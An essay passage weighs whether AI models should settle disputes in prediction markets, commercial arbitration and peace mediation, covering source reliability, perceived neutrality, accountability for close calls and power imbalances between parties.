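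The contract could avoid the problem by naming one authority, but that authority may be unreliable. Hall describes a contract about territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. Hall therefore recommends using several varied sources. This makes manipulation harder, but the original problem returns whenever the sources conflict. The drafter could rank the sources or say what happens if they disagree, which works well for conflicts the drafter foresees.

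When the contract doesn't cover a question, a fixed model will still answer it, based on whatever its training and prompt lead it to treat as authoritative. Models developed in different countries might well give different weight to a government's announcement. Traders can at least test the model on past disputed elections before they buy, and stay out of the market if they dislike its approach.

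People outside the market may have no choice about whether an AI arbiter settles a dispute that affects them. Suppose an oil company has promised to pay "the legitimate government of Venezuela", and two rival officials claim the money. An arbiter that follows official announcements would favour one official, and an arbiter that follows international reporting might favour the other. Citizens would bear the consequences without having agreed to the arbiter. An arbitration clause gives the arbiter authority over the companies that signed it, but it can't make everyone else see its decision as legitimate.

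### Whether a person should decide close calls

Posner accepts that AI will play a growing part in judging but wants people to keep deciding the cases that could go either way. "I want a human to flip the coin so ..." he said in the same lecture.

Posner's remark doesn't assume that a person would be more accurate, since accuracy hardly matters in a true toss-up, where neither answer is clearly better. But a human judge can take responsibility for the choice. People can criticise the judge's reasons, and in many places they can vote the judge out or appeal to a higher court. Posner also stressed that judges work within a complex institution that responds to political and social pressure, which would be hard to recreate around an AI.

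This argument is stronger for courts than for arbitration. Most awards are confidential, and courts rarely review their merits, so the public has little chance to debate how an arbitrator decided a close case. The parties can choose not to appoint the same arbitrator again, but they have the same option with an AI model.

Parties who distrust each other may reasonably prefer an AI arbitrator. Hall's main complaint about human decision-makers is that they may have money at stake. His example is credit default swaps, which pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred, and critics have complained of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent outcomes. Someone who suspects that committee members have bet on the other side might prefer a model with a fixed prompt, even if the committee knows more about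 debt.

For this to work, both sides have to believe that the model is neutral. A Chinese state company might not trust an American model, or an American company a Chinese one. Arbitration Matters reports that the Master of the Rolls, England's senior civil judge, has raised concerns about whether an AI arbitrator would be impartial and independent, but still treats the parties' choice as the guiding principle. Two wary companies could each test the model privately and sign only if both were satisfied.

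Most companies would refuse to settle a close dispute over a large claim by tossing a coin, even though the coin would be neutral and cost less than any model, and neither side could practise against it beforehand. They want someone to consider their arguments and give reasons. An AI arbiter can do some of this, and whether it does enough is partly for the parties to judge. Some will reasonably want a person for the close cases and a model for the rest.

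### Peace mediation

In peace talks, nobody can order the parties to accept a settlement, and one that looks sensible to outsiders may be unacceptable to people who have lost relatives in the fighting. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which draws on discussions with mediators, officials and technology companies, therefore recommends using AI to support human-led work. AI could analyse the causes of a conflict, suggest options for an agreement and help monitor a ceasefire. But the report warns that trying to shortcut the slow work of building relationships could do more harm than good.

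These recommendations rest more on professional experience than on experiments, and mediators have an obvious interest in having humans do the mediating. Still, their concern is plausible. A model could draft twenty ceasefire plans overnight, but a commander deciding whether to withdraw troops also needs to believe that the other side will keep its promises. A human mediator who has spent months with both sides may provide some of that confidence.

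Mathen and Sharma (2025), in *Re-Programming Peace*, warn that biased systems and unequal access to technology could strengthen powerful actors and undermine trust in the process. A government with its own analysts and models might have detailed forecasts of every proposal while a rebel group or displaced community has none. A mediator could reduce this imbalance by giving all sides the same tools and help using them, provided they trust the mediator with what they type.
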